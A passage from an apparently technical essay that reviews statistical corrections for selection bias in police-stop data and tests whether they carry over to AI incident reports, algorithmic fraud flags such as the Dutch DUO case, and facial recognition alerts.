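The economist Roland Fryer (2019) had used the New York files to compare force against stopped civilians of different races, controlling for precinct, year, the civilian's behaviour and many other details. Across several police datasets, Fryer reported racial bias in lower-level force but none in shootings. Knox and colleagues repeated the analysis of lower-level force with and without their correction. They also restored stops that Fryer had dropped. When studying a severe kind of force, such as the use of a baton, Fryer had excluded every stop in which officers used only milder force, which removed up to 21.5% of all the records.

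Knox and colleagues used two earlier studies of New York stops to estimate ρ. Gelman, Fagan and Kiss (2007) compared each group's stops in 1998 and 1999 with its arrests in the previous year, by precinct and type of crime. From this, Knox and colleagues calculated that differences in offending could not explain 32% of the stops of Black civilians or 35% of the stops of Hispanic civilians. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) found that stops of Black civilians produced evidence of the suspected crime 2.5% of the time, compared with 3.8% for similar stops of white civilians, which implies a ρ of at least 0.34.

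Knox and colleagues are somewhat reassured that these figures are close, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because 0.34 is a minimum and the true value could be much higher. The 0.32 figure treats past arrests as a measure of offending, so it is too low if police also discriminate in arrests, as Knox and colleagues expect. It could be too high if the groups differ in public behaviour that attracts officers' attention but seldom leads to arrest.

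In these records, police used force against Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times, counting laying hands on someone and anything more severe. The uncorrected estimate is that about 75,000 of these uses (10%) were due to race, and the corrected estimate is about 307,000 (39%). The correction is proportional to ρ, the assumed share of discriminatory stops, so halving ρ would still give an estimate of about 191,000.

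Two published corrections affect some of the detailed figures. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo's *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that a coding error made the main table use a ρ of 0.35 for Black civilians instead of 0.32. For handcuffing, the uncorrected method finds 3.9 extra cases per 1,000 stops when the civilian is Black rather than white. The original table gave a lower bound of 16.6. Scaling the correction back to 0.32 gives 15.5, the number in the article's text. The error does not change the conclusions, and the corrigendum does not revise the totals above. An earlier *Erratum* (2020) changes the lower bound for Hispanic civilians pushed against a wall by officers from 26 to 22 extra cases per 1,000 stops. The corrected bound is about nine times the uncorrected method's estimate of 2.4.

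### Can stop records suffice on their own?

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) objected that an analyst may not need to know anything about discrimination in stops. They were interested in a narrower quantity, the effect of race on what happens after the stop. Their standard example has two decision-makers, an officer who arrests people and a prosecutor who decides whether to charge them. To isolate the prosecutor's discrimination, they imagine changing the prosecutor's perception of a person's race after the arrest. Ordinary comparisons of arrested people then give the right answer under a condition they call subset ignorability. For police force, it reads

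Y(d, 1) ⊥ D, among people whom officers stopped, given X.

This condition means that, among civilians stopped in the same recorded context, officers would have used force at the same rate against the minority and white groups if they had treated everyone as white, and also if they had treated everyone as a minority. The example above violates this condition. If officers had treated everyone stopped as a minority, they would have used force against 24% of the minority group but 30% of the white group, because the white group contains only serious cases. The ordinary comparison therefore shows no difference even though officers use more force against minority civilians in serious stops.

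Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, replied that subset ignorability would hold only by coincidence. If race is as good as random at the start of encounters and there are no white-only stops, the condition requires officers to be exactly as violent towards jaywalkers as towards people committing assault. If there are white-only stops, it can hold without this, but only for particular combinations of numbers. In one of their illustrations, two sevenths of the potential stops are always-stops, four sevenths are minority-only and one seventh are white-only. If officers would use force against minority civilians in 100%, 75% and 50% of these respectively, that rate averages 83% across both minority and white stops. A small change to any of these figures would make the two averages differ. When race is not as good as random, the bias from unrecorded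 differences has to cancel the bias from selection exactly.

Knox and colleagues conceded that their original article was imprecise in calling its assumptions necessary for identifying causal effects, since an analyst can always assume something else. They also report that their critics withdrew one counterexample, which had left out the effect of race on stops.

The reply is convincing for street stops, where the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, partly on the basis of impressions that nobody records. It is less convincing for the prosecutor. If a prosecutor decides every case from a written file that researchers also have, two people with identical files look the same to the prosecutor apart from race, whatever led to their arrests, and this requires no coincidence. The reply in effect allows for this, because it accepts that selection bias disappears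 if the unrecorded factors behind the first decision don't influence the second. The bias therefore depends on whether researchers can see everything that influenced the later decision.

Even where subset ignorability holds, the estimate it supports captures only part of the effect of race. A prosecutor may treat all arrested people equally even though many of them would never have been arrested if they were white. For this reason, Knox and colleagues prefer to measure the effect of race over the whole encounter. They add that the narrower estimate makes little sense for police use of force, because it depends on what officers would have done to people they would in fact have let go.

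### Comparing the mix of stops with the mix of encounters

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, avoid ρ altogether by estimating a ratio: how many times more likely is force in an encounter with a minority civilian than in the same encounter with a white one? There is no force without a stop, so for either race

P(force, given race) = P(force, given stop and race) × P(stop, given race).

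Dividing the minority version by the white version gives the risk ratio as the ratio of force rates among stopped people, times the ratio of the two groups' chances of being stopped. Those chances are unknown, but Bayes' rule rewrites each of them:

P(stop, given race) = P(race, given stop) × P(stop) / P(race).

The overall chance of a stop, P(stop), is the same in both versions and cancels. What remains is

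risk ratio = (f₁ / f₀) × (minority stops / white stops) ÷ (minority encounters / white encounters).

Zhao and colleagues call the last two terms together the bias factor, which measures how over-represented minority civilians are in stops compared with encounters. In the example, f₁/f₀ is 1, there are 300 minority stops and 200 white stops, and encounters are equal, so the risk ratio is 1.5. This matches the table, which shows force in 7.2% of encounters with minority civilians and 4.8% of encounters with white civilians. In a more extreme example from Zhao and colleagues, minority civilians make up 80% of stops but only 25% of encounters, so the bias factor is 4 divided by one third, or 12.

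This formula requires fewer assumptions than the bounds do. It still assumes that force never occurs without a recorded stop and that race is as good as random given the context, but it allows white-only stops and makes no assumption about which stops are more prone to force. With the 50 white-only encounters added to the example, the formula gives 1.33, the true ratio of 72 to 54. The analyst needs only the racial mix of encounters, not their number, and a representative sample could supply that mix.

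Zhao and colleagues give another reason to study all encounters, because the effect among recorded cases can differ in sign from the overall effect. They construct examples in which officers discriminate against minority civilians in both stops and force, yet the average effect among stops is negative. These examples depend on stops that would happen only if the civilian were white, which Knox and colleagues assume do not occur.

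Zhao and colleagues compared Black and white civilians in the New York files, counting force of any kind. Nobody has data on the racial mix of all encounters there, so they tried several substitutes, including the Current Population Survey, which describes residents of the metropolitan area within New York State, and the Police-Public Contact Survey, which asks people across the US about their dealings with police.

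| Stand-in for the racial mix of encounters | Risk ratio, Black to white | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (stopped people only) | 1.29 | 1.28–1.30 |
| Residents of the New York metropolitan area | 13.6 | 12.8–14.3 |
| National contact survey, large metropolitan areas | 16.7 | 15.4–18.4 |
| The same, weighted by number of police contacts | 19.9 | 14.2–29.0 |
| National contact survey, people stopped in public | 29.2 | 23.5–36.5 |
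| National contact survey, all respondents | 32.3 | 31.3–33.3 |

The corrected estimates range from 13.6 to 32.3. They all use the same stop records and differ only in the racial mix of encounters. The formula divides by the ratio of Black to white civilians in encounters, which is about 2.4 times as high among New York residents as in the full national survey, so the New York figures give the lower estimate. Restricting the survey to large metropolitan areas brings its estimate much closer to the New York one. The lower estimates deserve more weight because a national sample is a poor guide to whom officers meet in New York. The intervals are narrow, and several do not overlap, but they are misleading because they account for sampling error and not for using the wrong population.

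The lower estimates could also be too high. If officers spend most of their time in Black neighbourhoods, they see far more Black civilians than a count of metropolitan residents implies. To bring 13.6 down to 2, however, the ratio of Black to white civilians in encounters would have to be almost seven times the ratio among residents. Patrol patterns alone seem unlikely to raise it that much across the whole city, though they could account for a good part of the gap. The table's estimates also don't adjust for where or when an encounter happened, or for what the civilian was doing.

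Comparing the stops in each precinct with its residents deals with part of this problem. The corrected ratio is higher than the uncorrected one almost everywhere, and above 30 in several precincts. In some of the exceptions, resident counts are a very poor benchmark. The Central Park precinct, for example, had 25 recorded residents, but most of the people officers saw there were presumably visitors. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried assuming that one encounter in ten involves somebody from elsewhere in the city. This pulled the precinct estimates closer together, especially in precincts where nearly all residents were white or nearly all were Black.

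Phone location data could improve on resident counts by showing who is in a precinct at a given hour. But the data do not include phone owners' race, so analysts would have to guess it, for example from the neighbourhood where a phone is located overnight. A phone's presence on a street also does not show that an officer saw its owner.

Knox and colleagues propose measuring encounters directly in traffic policing. Speed cameras photograph every passing car, and researchers could match the number plates to police records to see which drivers officers stopped and what happened next. The cameras would also capture most of what an officer sees before a stop, such as the car's speed and condition, which makes it more plausible that race is as good as random given the recorded context. With counts of all encounters, researchers could identify the average effect of race per encounter without an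 outside estimate of ρ. The design would not work for shootings, which are too rare to appear in a feasible sample.

### Relaxing two assumptions together

Even with better data on encounters, race might not be as good as randomly assigned within a given context. Suppose two officers share a beat and each stops 100 people, all of whom they would have stopped whatever their race. One officer uses force in 30% of stops and the other in 10%, also regardless of race. The more forceful officer prefers blocks where 60 of the 100 people stopped are minority civilians, while the other works where 40 are. Minority civilians then suffer force in 22 of their 100 stops and white civilians in 18, a real disparity even though neither officer treats anyone differently because of race.

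Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026), in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, test how much of this kind of variation the New York findings can withstand. Their sensitivity analysis sets an assumed level of discrimination in stops and a limit, Γ (gamma), on how much the odds of meeting a minority civilian can differ between encounters in the same recorded context. When Γ is 1, all encounters in that context have the same odds. In the example of the two officers, the odds are 60 to 40 and 40 to 60, so Γ is 2.25.

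The analysis first adds the encounters missing from the files, which are assumed to all involve white civilians whom officers neither stopped nor used force against. In the earlier example, adding 100 of them to the 200 white stops lowers the white force rate from 24% to 16% and reveals a gap of 8 percentage points. Using the completed dataset, the analysis then looks for the pattern of encounters, within the limit set by Γ, that would explain as much of the gap as possible without discrimination in force. If the gap is still statistically significant under that pattern, the conclusion holds for every pattern within the limit. The missing encounters have to be added first because Γ describes the odds across all potential stops, including the unrecorded ones. Testing Γ on the recorded stops alone amounts to assuming that officers never discriminate in whom they stop.

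Leavitt and colleagues applied this to stops of males aged 17 to 26. They left out stops where a dispatcher had sent the officer after a particular suspect, since the suspect's race might then be settled in advance. They compared stops that matched on location, season, time of day and several other details. Before any correction, force was 2.3 percentage points more common in minority stops than in white ones. A Γ of only about 1.06 would be enough to make that difference statistically insignificant.

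Allowing for discrimination in stops makes the disparity in force larger and harder to explain away. When assumed discrimination in stops is set at 0.34, a value from the range that Knox and colleagues used, the disparity is substantial, and the evidence of discrimination in force remains significant until Γ reaches 1.33. Assuming more discrimination in stops does not raise that threshold much.

A Γ of 1.33 is small. Leavitt and colleagues used census data to check whether differences of this size are possible, since an officer can choose which blocks to patrol but cannot change who lives there. Accounting for these limits raised the threshold only to about 1.37. At that level, if one encounter has a 50% chance of being with a minority civilian, another in the same context could have a 58% chance. About 77% of the encounters were in areas where the racial make-up of neighbouring blocks varies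 enough to allow such differences. Many files also lack the officer's exact location, with the beat missing in about 80% of them, so some comparisons cover a whole precinct, within which patrols could differ considerably.

The census check shows that such patrol patterns are possible, but not that they occurred or that the officers who met more minority civilians were also quicker to use force. The loss of statistical significance beyond the threshold does not rule out discrimination either, since the range of plausible effects includes zero but lies mostly above it. The evidence for a large disparity in force is therefore much stronger than the evidence about its cause, which affects the choice of remedy. Training and individual accountability make sense if officers respond differently to minority civilians in the same situation, but a police force would do better to change where the more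 forceful officers patrol if the disparity arises because those officers meet more minority civilians.

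## Do the police-stop methods carry over to AI incident reports?

Selection comes before the harm in a police stop, since an officer stops a civilian and may then use force, but after the harm in an incident report, since a person is harmed and may then report it. The main police-stop methods therefore fail on incident reports, though they still work for AI systems that select people themselves, such as fraud detectors. The police studies do not discuss incident reports, so the conclusions about reporting below are deduced from their formulas.

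| | Police stops | Incident reports | AI system that selects people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Group, stop, force | Group, harm, report | Group, flag, harm |
| Who selects | The officer | The harmed person | The system, sometimes with staff |
| What the file holds | Stops with and without force | Reported harms only | Flags with and without harm |
| People outside the file | Suffered no force | May have suffered harm | Suffered no harm of this kind |
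| What is usually missing | The mix of people officers saw | Harmed people who did not report | Which flags were wrong |

### Unreported harm is not zero

The corrections for police records assume that officers use no force against people they do not stop, so researchers can treat the force against those people as zero even without records of them. Knox and colleagues contrast this with truncation by death, where the outcome is undefined, as with the later quality of life of a patient who has died. An unreported AI harm differs from both cases because it did happen, so its value is defined and is not zero, but the incident data does not include it.

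In symbols, a group's harm rate has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm, given report) × P(report) + P(harm, given no report) × P(no report).

The police formulas omit the second part because its counterpart, force without a stop, is zero. In the running example, omitting the second part would discard 90% of group A's harm and 97% of group B's. Group A's harm rate of 2% consists of 0.2% from reporters and 1.8% from non-reporters. Group B's rate of 4% consists of 0.12% from reporters and 3.88% from non-reporters.

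The method uses police files that list every stop, including those without force. If harm is treated as the stop and the report as force, the analyst needs a matching list of every harmed person, including those who never reported. The assumption holds under this relabelling if there are no false reports, because every report then follows an actual harm. But an analyst with such a list would not need the method.

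A file of valid incident reports also contains only cases of harm, whereas the New York records let an analyst compare stops that involved force with stops that did not. A closer parallel in policing is a 2019 study that looked only at fatal shootings. It found that most victims were white and concluded that there was no bias against minorities. Knox and colleagues object that this conclusion assumes police encounter equal numbers of white and minority civilians. The researchers eventually retracted the study, according to Knox (2021).

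In policing, adding the uneventful cases can repair such a dataset. Knox describes a study of Chicago officers that used records of 2.9 million shifts, including those in which nothing happened. When the researchers imitated earlier work by using only enforcement records, they found that leaving out uneventful shifts could produce wrong conclusions. An AI company's usage logs similarly include the interactions that nobody reported, but these can't be assumed uneventful, because an unreported interaction may well have ended in harm, whereas a shift without recorded force probably involved no force.

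### The running example in the risk-ratio formula

The formula from Zhao and colleagues needs the fewest assumptions of the police methods, so it is the fairest one to try. With reports in place of stops, valid reports in place of force and B in place of minority civilians, it becomes

(B's share of valid reports / A's share) × (B's reports / A's reports) ÷ (B's exposure / A's exposure).

Every report in the running example is valid, so the first term is 100% divided by 100%, or 1. The second is 60/200, or 0.3, and the third is 50,000/100,000, or 0.5. The result is 1 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

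This is the ratio of the two report rates, which the analyst could have found by division. The formula correctly compares how often an interaction ends in a *reported* harm, an outcome that is zero for everyone who does not report. The true harm ratio is 2. The result differs from it by a factor of 0.3, the ratio of reporting propensities, which none of the formula's three terms contains. The analyst therefore gets the direction of the disparity wrong, even with the exact counterpart of the mix of encounters, the input that is hard to obtain in policing.

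The bounds method works no better. Its estimate for stopped minority civilians was f₁ − (1 − ρ) × f₀, where f₁ and f₀ are the force rates in minority and white stops and ρ is the assumed share of minority-only stops. In a file where every case is a harm, f₁ and f₀ are both 1, so the estimate equals ρ, the value the analyst assumed.

### AI systems that select people

The police-stop methods carry over when an AI system selects people, provided that only those selected can suffer the harm and a log records everyone selected. Fraud detection can meet both conditions. A benefits agency can wrongly cut off a claimant for suspected fraud only after its system flags them, and it can record every flag.

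Suppose the running example involves such a system. It screens 100,000 claims from group A and 50,000 from group B, and flags 4,000 in each group. Half of the flags in each group are wrong, so 2,000 people in each are wrongly accused, and the harm rates are 2% for A and 4% for B, as before. Dividing B's figures by A's, the first term is 50% ÷ 50% = 1, the flag ratio is 4,000 ÷ 4,000 = 1, and the exposure ratio is 50,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.5. The formula gives 1 × 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, which is the true harm ratio.

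That calculation assumes the agency knows which flags were wrong. If it finds out only when people appeal, and 10% of wrongly accused people in A appeal and 3% in B do, it will know of 200 wrong flags in A and 60 in B. The first term becomes 1.5% divided by 5%, or 0.3, and the formula again gives 0.6. A complete log of flags does not help if the agency relies on complaints to learn which flags did harm.

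Whether the method applies can also depend on the type of harm. For example, a system that removes abusive posts from a social network can wrongly remove a post or leave abuse online. Wrongful removal affects only people whose posts the system removes, and the company can log every removal. Abuse left online harms its targets without the system selecting anything. A removal log could therefore support a comparison of wrongful removals between groups, but not of exposure to abuse. Medical triage has the same problem when the main danger is that the software misses a sick patient.

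A Dutch case comes close to meeting the conditions. From 2012 to 2023 the student finance agency DUO used a simple algorithm to look for students who claimed the grant for living away from home while living with their parents. It assigned risk scores based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' address. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2014 risk scores of 248,649 students. The national statistics office provided the share of students with a non-European background for each combination of the three traits, but not any individual's background.

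Because the algorithm scored the whole population, researchers don't have to guess the mix of encounters, unlike in New York. Holstege and colleagues sorted the students whom the algorithm could score into three clusters without using the students' backgrounds.

| Cluster in 2014 | Students | Classed as high-risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
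| Mostly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

If background makes no further difference within a cluster, these figures imply that the algorithm classed about 28% of students with a non-European background as high-risk, compared with 18% of the others, a ratio of about 1.5. This is a rough calculation from the published percentages, and Holstege and colleagues do not report it.

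The ratio describes who was flagged, not who was wrongly accused. Of the 298,882 students in the two years studied, DUO knew whether a grant was justified only for the 3,179 its staff had reviewed. Holstege and colleagues therefore compared flags, which is reasonable if a high-risk label is itself a disadvantage. The reviewed students would be a poor basis for estimating wrongful accusations because staff mostly investigated students with high scores.

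The algorithm was also only part of the selection, because staff decided whom to investigate. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often than others even when the algorithm rated the risk as low. An audit of the scores alone would miss this disparity. The log has to include human choices as well as automated ones, just as police files have to include every stop.

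In live facial recognition, the selections are on record but the exposure is not. London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras that compare passing faces with a watchlist and alert officers to possible matches. Officers then decide whether to stop the person. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. Officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke to the others for less than five minutes.

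If the false alert is the harm under study, the first term is 1 and the second is 8/2, or 4. The formula then divides 4 by the ratio of Black to other people among those scanned. The result is 16 if a fifth of those scanned were Black, and 4 if half were. The police delete the biometric data of anyone who does not trigger an alert, so someone would have to estimate the ratio at the scene.

The police say that the sample is very small and that the imbalance is not statistically significant. Under a standard exact test, and assuming the alerts were independent, the imbalance would be non-significant only if Black people made up at least 44% of those scanned. That may be true of some of the places where the cameras were used. The sample will grow slowly. The London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the text of a motion, reports only 12 false alerts for 2025.

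### What could hide a person's group?

Grogger and Ridgeway introduced the "veil of darkness" comparison of police stops in 2006. It assumes that officers are less able to select drivers by race at night because they can't see a driver's race as easily. Sunset moves through the year, so analysts can compare stops at the same time of day in light and in darkness. Suppose minority drivers make up 50% of the people stopped at 7 p.m. when it is light, but 40% when it is dark. The ratio of minority to white drivers stopped is then 1 in daylight and 0.67 in darkness, which suggests that daylight stops over-represent minority drivers by a factor of 1.5.

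Zhao and colleagues suggest using night-time stops in this way to estimate the bias factor, the part of their formula that corrects for selection. This requires the racial mix of drivers to be the same by day and by night.

With incident reports, the person who was harmed decides whether to report, and darkness can't hide people's own group from them. An anonymous form is at most a partial substitute. It hides the reporter's group from the company and could remove the fear of reprisal, but people still have to notice the harm and know where to report it. In the earlier breakdown of the running example, B's members were less likely than A's to complete each of the three steps. If anonymity closed only the gap in the last step, filing the report, the ratio of reporting propensities would rise from 0.3 to 0.6 × 0.625, or 0.375. An analyst who assumed that both groups reported at the same rate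 when anonymous would estimate the harm ratio as 2 × 0.375, or 0.75, and would still wrongly conclude that B was better off than A.

A better counterpart to darkness would be a period in which the software records failures automatically, so that nobody decides whether to report. If it recorded every harm in the running example, the records would show equal numbers for A and B, a ratio of 1. Voluntary reports have a ratio of 0.3. Dividing 0.3 by 1 gives the ratio of reporting propensities, and dividing the report-rate ratio of 0.6 by that gives the true harm ratio of 2. The automatic records would already show the harm ratio for that period, so the correction is useful for other periods, when only voluntary reports exist.

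This works only if the software detects harm equally well in both groups. If a monitor misses failures in B's dialect, its detection depends on group, as voluntary reporting does. People must also report the harms the software can detect in much the same way as those it can't. A failed payment leaves a clear record, but a misleading answer about a medicine may not, and the gap in reporting between the groups could be quite different for the two.

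The comparison fits better where someone other than the harmed person makes a choice. A company could hide names and other signs of group membership from the staff who review complaints, and check whether the share of each group's complaints they uphold changes. That would test the reviewers for bias but provide no information about people who never complained.

Even when an AI system does the selecting, a veil-of-darkness test can detect only disparities that depend on the system having information about a person's group. DUO's algorithm never received students' migration background, but it still gave high scores more often to students with a non-European background because its three criteria were correlated with background. The test would not have detected this disparity.

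### Do upheld reports show who holds back?

Another police-stop method, the outcome test, compares how often searches of different groups find drugs or weapons. The economist Gary Becker proposed the reasoning behind it in 1957. If officers find drugs or weapons less often when they search minority drivers than when they search white drivers, they may be searching minority drivers on weaker evidence. For incident reports, the equivalent measure is the share that reviewers uphold. If they uphold a larger share of B's reports than of A's, perhaps B's members report only when they have a strong case, and many others stay silent.

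The outcome test can mislead because it compares averages, while the question is about a threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before an officer searches or a person complains. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 5% or a 75% chance, and Black drivers either a 5% or a 50% chance. Officers search only the higher-risk drivers in each group, so searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers. The outcome test suggests bias against Black drivers, although officers apply the same threshold to everyone.

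The share of complaints upheld can mislead in the same way. Suppose each group has equal numbers of clear and doubtful potential complaints. Reviewers would uphold 90% of A's clear complaints and 65% of B's, perhaps because B's members have less documentation. They would uphold 40% of the doubtful ones in both groups. If everyone reports only clear cases, the upheld shares are 90% and 65%, which wrongly suggests that B's members complain on weaker grounds. If A's members report both kinds and B's report only the clear ones, the upheld share is 65% for both groups, even though half of B's potential complaints go unreported.

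Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that it produced misleading results in an analysis of 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. They proposed a threshold test, which estimates both each group's threshold and the spread of probabilities among its members. Pierson and colleagues applied it to stops by state police. Searches found contraband 28% of the time for both white and Black drivers, but the estimated threshold was 20% for white drivers and 16% for Black drivers.

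The threshold test depends heavily on its assumptions about that spread. Pierson and colleagues model each driver's probability of carrying contraband as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, object that the results are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not identify the thresholds. The model would have far less data if applied to reports, since group B has 60 reports and Pierson and colleagues had 470,000 searches for their location-level estimates.

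Gaebler and Goel propose the simpler approach of concluding that there is discrimination only if the decision rate and the success rate both point to it. In lending, a bank would have to approve Black applicants less often and receive repayment from Black borrowers more often. Gaebler and Goel prove that the two comparisons cannot both be wrong if the Black share of applicants with a given probability of repayment only rises or only falls as that probability increases.

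It is easy to prove that at least one comparison will show no sign of discrimination when a bank's threshold for Black applicants is no higher than for white ones. If Black applicants are generally better risks, the bank will approve them at least as often, so approval rates will show no sign of discrimination. If white applicants are better risks, white borrowers will repay at least as often, so repayment rates will show no sign of it.

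Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption with data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police searches, and found that it held approximately. In simulations based on those data, the combined test was nearly always right when it reached a conclusion. They applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 police agencies in California. It indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against Black people in searches and 32 against Hispanic people, and it was inconclusive for nearly all the rest. The ordinary outcome test, by contrast, suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people.

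An AI company could make both comparisons if it knew each group's exposure and reviewed every report. In the running example, B's report rate is lower than A's, but every report is valid, so the upheld shares are equal and the test is inconclusive. If reviewers instead upheld 90% of B's reports and 70% of A's, the test would indicate that B's members wait for a stronger case before reporting. The company would then have evidence of unequal reporting without having to find anyone who stayed silent.

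However, its assumption is much less safe for reports than for loans. Suppose each group has 10,000 interactions and everyone reports every problem. A's members encounter 100 blatant problems, of which reviewers uphold 95, and 100 subtle ones, of which they uphold 60. B's members encounter only 100 blatant problems, of which reviewers also uphold 95. B then has half as many reports as A and a higher upheld share, 95% against 77.5%, so the test indicates that B's members underreport. In fact, they report just as readily as A's members and suffer less harm. The assumption fails because B's share of cases falls from about half among interactions without problems to zero among subtle problems, then rises to half among blatant ones. An analyst cannot check for this pattern using voluntary reports alone, and incident monitoring is partly meant to discover differences in the kinds of harm that groups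 suffer.

Gaebler and Goel's test also requires unbiased records of success. That is plausible for contraband, which officers either find or do not. But a reviewer has to judge whether a complaint should be upheld, and reviewers who doubt B's members would uphold a smaller share of their complaints, which could hide the reluctance to report that the test is meant to detect. Even if the reviewers were fair and the assumption held, the test would show only which group has the higher threshold, not how much higher it is, so it could not be used to derive the harm ratio of 2 from the report-rate ratio of 0.6.

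## What follows if we can only bound how much reporting differs?

An analyst who suspects that B's members underreport harm, but doesn't know by how much, may still be able to set limits on reporting rates. It might be safe to assume that at least one in fifty harmed people files a report, or that harmed people in one group are at most three times as likely to report as those in another. Such limits give a range of harm rates instead of a single figure, and sometimes the range is enough for a decision.

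### Bounds on each group's harm rate

If no reports are false, a group's report rate is a lower bound on its harm rate. Bradshaw and Blei connect this with positive-unlabelled learning, a machine-learning setting in which a dataset marks only some of the positive cases and leaves the other positives unmarked along with the negatives. The number of marked cases is then a lower bound on the number of positives.

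A ceiling requires an assumption about reporting. The report rate equals h × p, so if p is at least some minimum, p_min, then

report rate ≤ h ≤ report rate ÷ p_min.

In the running example, the floors are 0.2% for A and 0.12% for B. Suppose the analyst is confident that at least 2% of harmed people in each group report. Then A's harm rate is at most 0.2% ÷ 0.02 = 10%, and B's is at most 6%. The true rates, 2% and 4%, lie within these ranges. The ceilings could be useful to a company that would withdraw the system if more than 10% of interactions ended in harm. They are almost useless for comparing the groups, because B's harm rate could be anywhere from 0.012 times A's (0.12% against 10%) to 30 times A's (6% against 0.2%).

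If the analyst knows each group's reporting propensity exactly, the range shrinks to a single value. *Using Victimization Reporting Rates to Estimate the Dark Figure of Domestic Violence* illustrates this with 100 recorded incidents, 80 involving older victims who report half the time and 20 involving younger victims who report 40% of the time. The estimated total is 80 ÷ 0.5 + 20 ÷ 0.4 = 210. Applying the older victims' rate to everyone would give a similar total, 200. Errors in the assumed propensity matter much more when few people report. For group B, assuming a propensity of 4% when the truth is 3% cuts the estimate from 2,000 harmed people to 1,500.

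False reports reduce the lower bound on a group's harm rate. If up to a fifth of A's reports might be false, the analyst can only be sure that A's harm rate is at least 0.16%.

### The break-even reporting ratio

For comparing groups, it is better to bound the ratio of the two propensities directly. In the running example,

harm ratio (B to A) = 0.6 × (A's propensity ÷ B's propensity).

B is therefore harmed more than A only if A's members report more than 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times as readily as B's. The analyst can calculate this break-even figure from the reports and the exposure, without knowing either group's propensity to report. The table gives the possible harm ratios for other limits on how much the propensities differ.

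| Largest difference in propensity, in either direction | Possible harm ratio, B to A |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| 1.67 times | 0.36 to 1 |
| 2 times | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| 3.33 times | 0.18 to 2 |
| 5 times | 0.12 to 3 |

This is a sensitivity analysis, like the one that Leavitt and colleagues ran on police stops. Manski has long argued for presenting results this way, starting with the range that the data allow on their own and then showing how much each added assumption narrows it. Readers can then use the narrowest range whose assumptions they accept. For example, someone who is sure that B's members report no more readily than A's can raise the lower end of every range in the table to 0.6.

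An analyst who allows for a twofold difference in reporting cannot tell which group is worse off, because the range of possible harm ratios includes 1. The range also excludes the true harm ratio of 2, because A's members report 3.33 times as readily. The range is sure to include the true ratio only if the assumed limit is at least as large as the actual difference in reporting, and people who have never measured reporting may well set the limit too low.

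Whether 1.67 is a large difference depends on the setting. In the earlier breakdown, 50% of A's harmed members noticed the harm and 30% of B's did, a ratio of 1.67. That difference alone would make the two harm rates equal, and if A's members were also more likely to know where to report or to bother reporting, B would have the higher harm rate. If the harm is a failed payment, which everyone notices, a ratio of 1.67 is harder to believe.

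Sampling error makes the break-even figure uncertain. With 200 and 60 reports, a standard 95% interval runs from about 1.25 to 2.2, so the analyst could be fairly confident that B is harmed more only if A's propensity were at least 2.2 times B's. False reports also shift the figure, which would fall to 1.33 if a fifth of A's reports were false and all of B's were valid.

### Over-representation among reports

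Real systems serve many groups, and their reports arrive over months. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai and colleagues adapt the same reasoning to this situation by comparing each group's share of reports with its share of exposure. If a group makes up 10% of a bank's loan applicants and 17.5% of its complainants, it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. The person running the database picks a threshold, β, and flags any group whose over-representation exceeds it.

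Dai and colleagues define a group's report-to-incidence ratio as the number of reports divided by the number of harms in that group. Without false reports, this ratio is the reporting propensity, p. False reports raise it, so it can exceed 1. They also define relative risk as a group's harm rate divided by the harm rate of the whole population. Relative risk therefore compares A and B each with an average that includes both, while the harm ratio used so far compares B with A.

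Their main result takes a few lines to prove:

1. A group's over-representation equals its report rate divided by the overall report rate. A group with 10% of the exposure and 17.5% of the reports files 1.75 times as many reports per exposure as the population does.
2. Any report rate equals the harm rate times the report-to-incidence ratio, for one group or for everybody.
3. Dividing the group's version by the population's version gives over-representation = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ overall report-to-incidence ratio).
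4. Suppose the last term is at most b, meaning that the group files at most b times as many reports per harm as average. If its over-representation is at least β, its relative risk must be at least β ÷ b.

For instance, suppose no group files more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm. A group over-represented by a factor of 1.75 then has a relative risk of at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4. The break-even figure in this version equals the over-representation, 1.75, because the group could be at or below average risk only if it filed at least 1.75 times as many reports per harm as average.

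A mistake in a group's share of the exposure has the same effect as unequal reporting. If a bank counts applicants instead of applications, and one group's members each apply twice as often as everyone else, that group will look twice as over-represented per application as it is. Dai and colleagues exclude news-based catalogues. Santoro reports that the AI Incident Database is working with MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact to go beyond raw incident counts, but a catalogue that covers every AI system has no single population from which to calculate each group's share.

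### Allowing for false reports

Dai and colleagues also derive a formula for a group's absolute harm rate when some reports are false. Let f be the probability that an exposure without harm leads to a report. The group's report rate is then h × p from the harmed plus (1 − h) × f from everyone else, and solving for h gives

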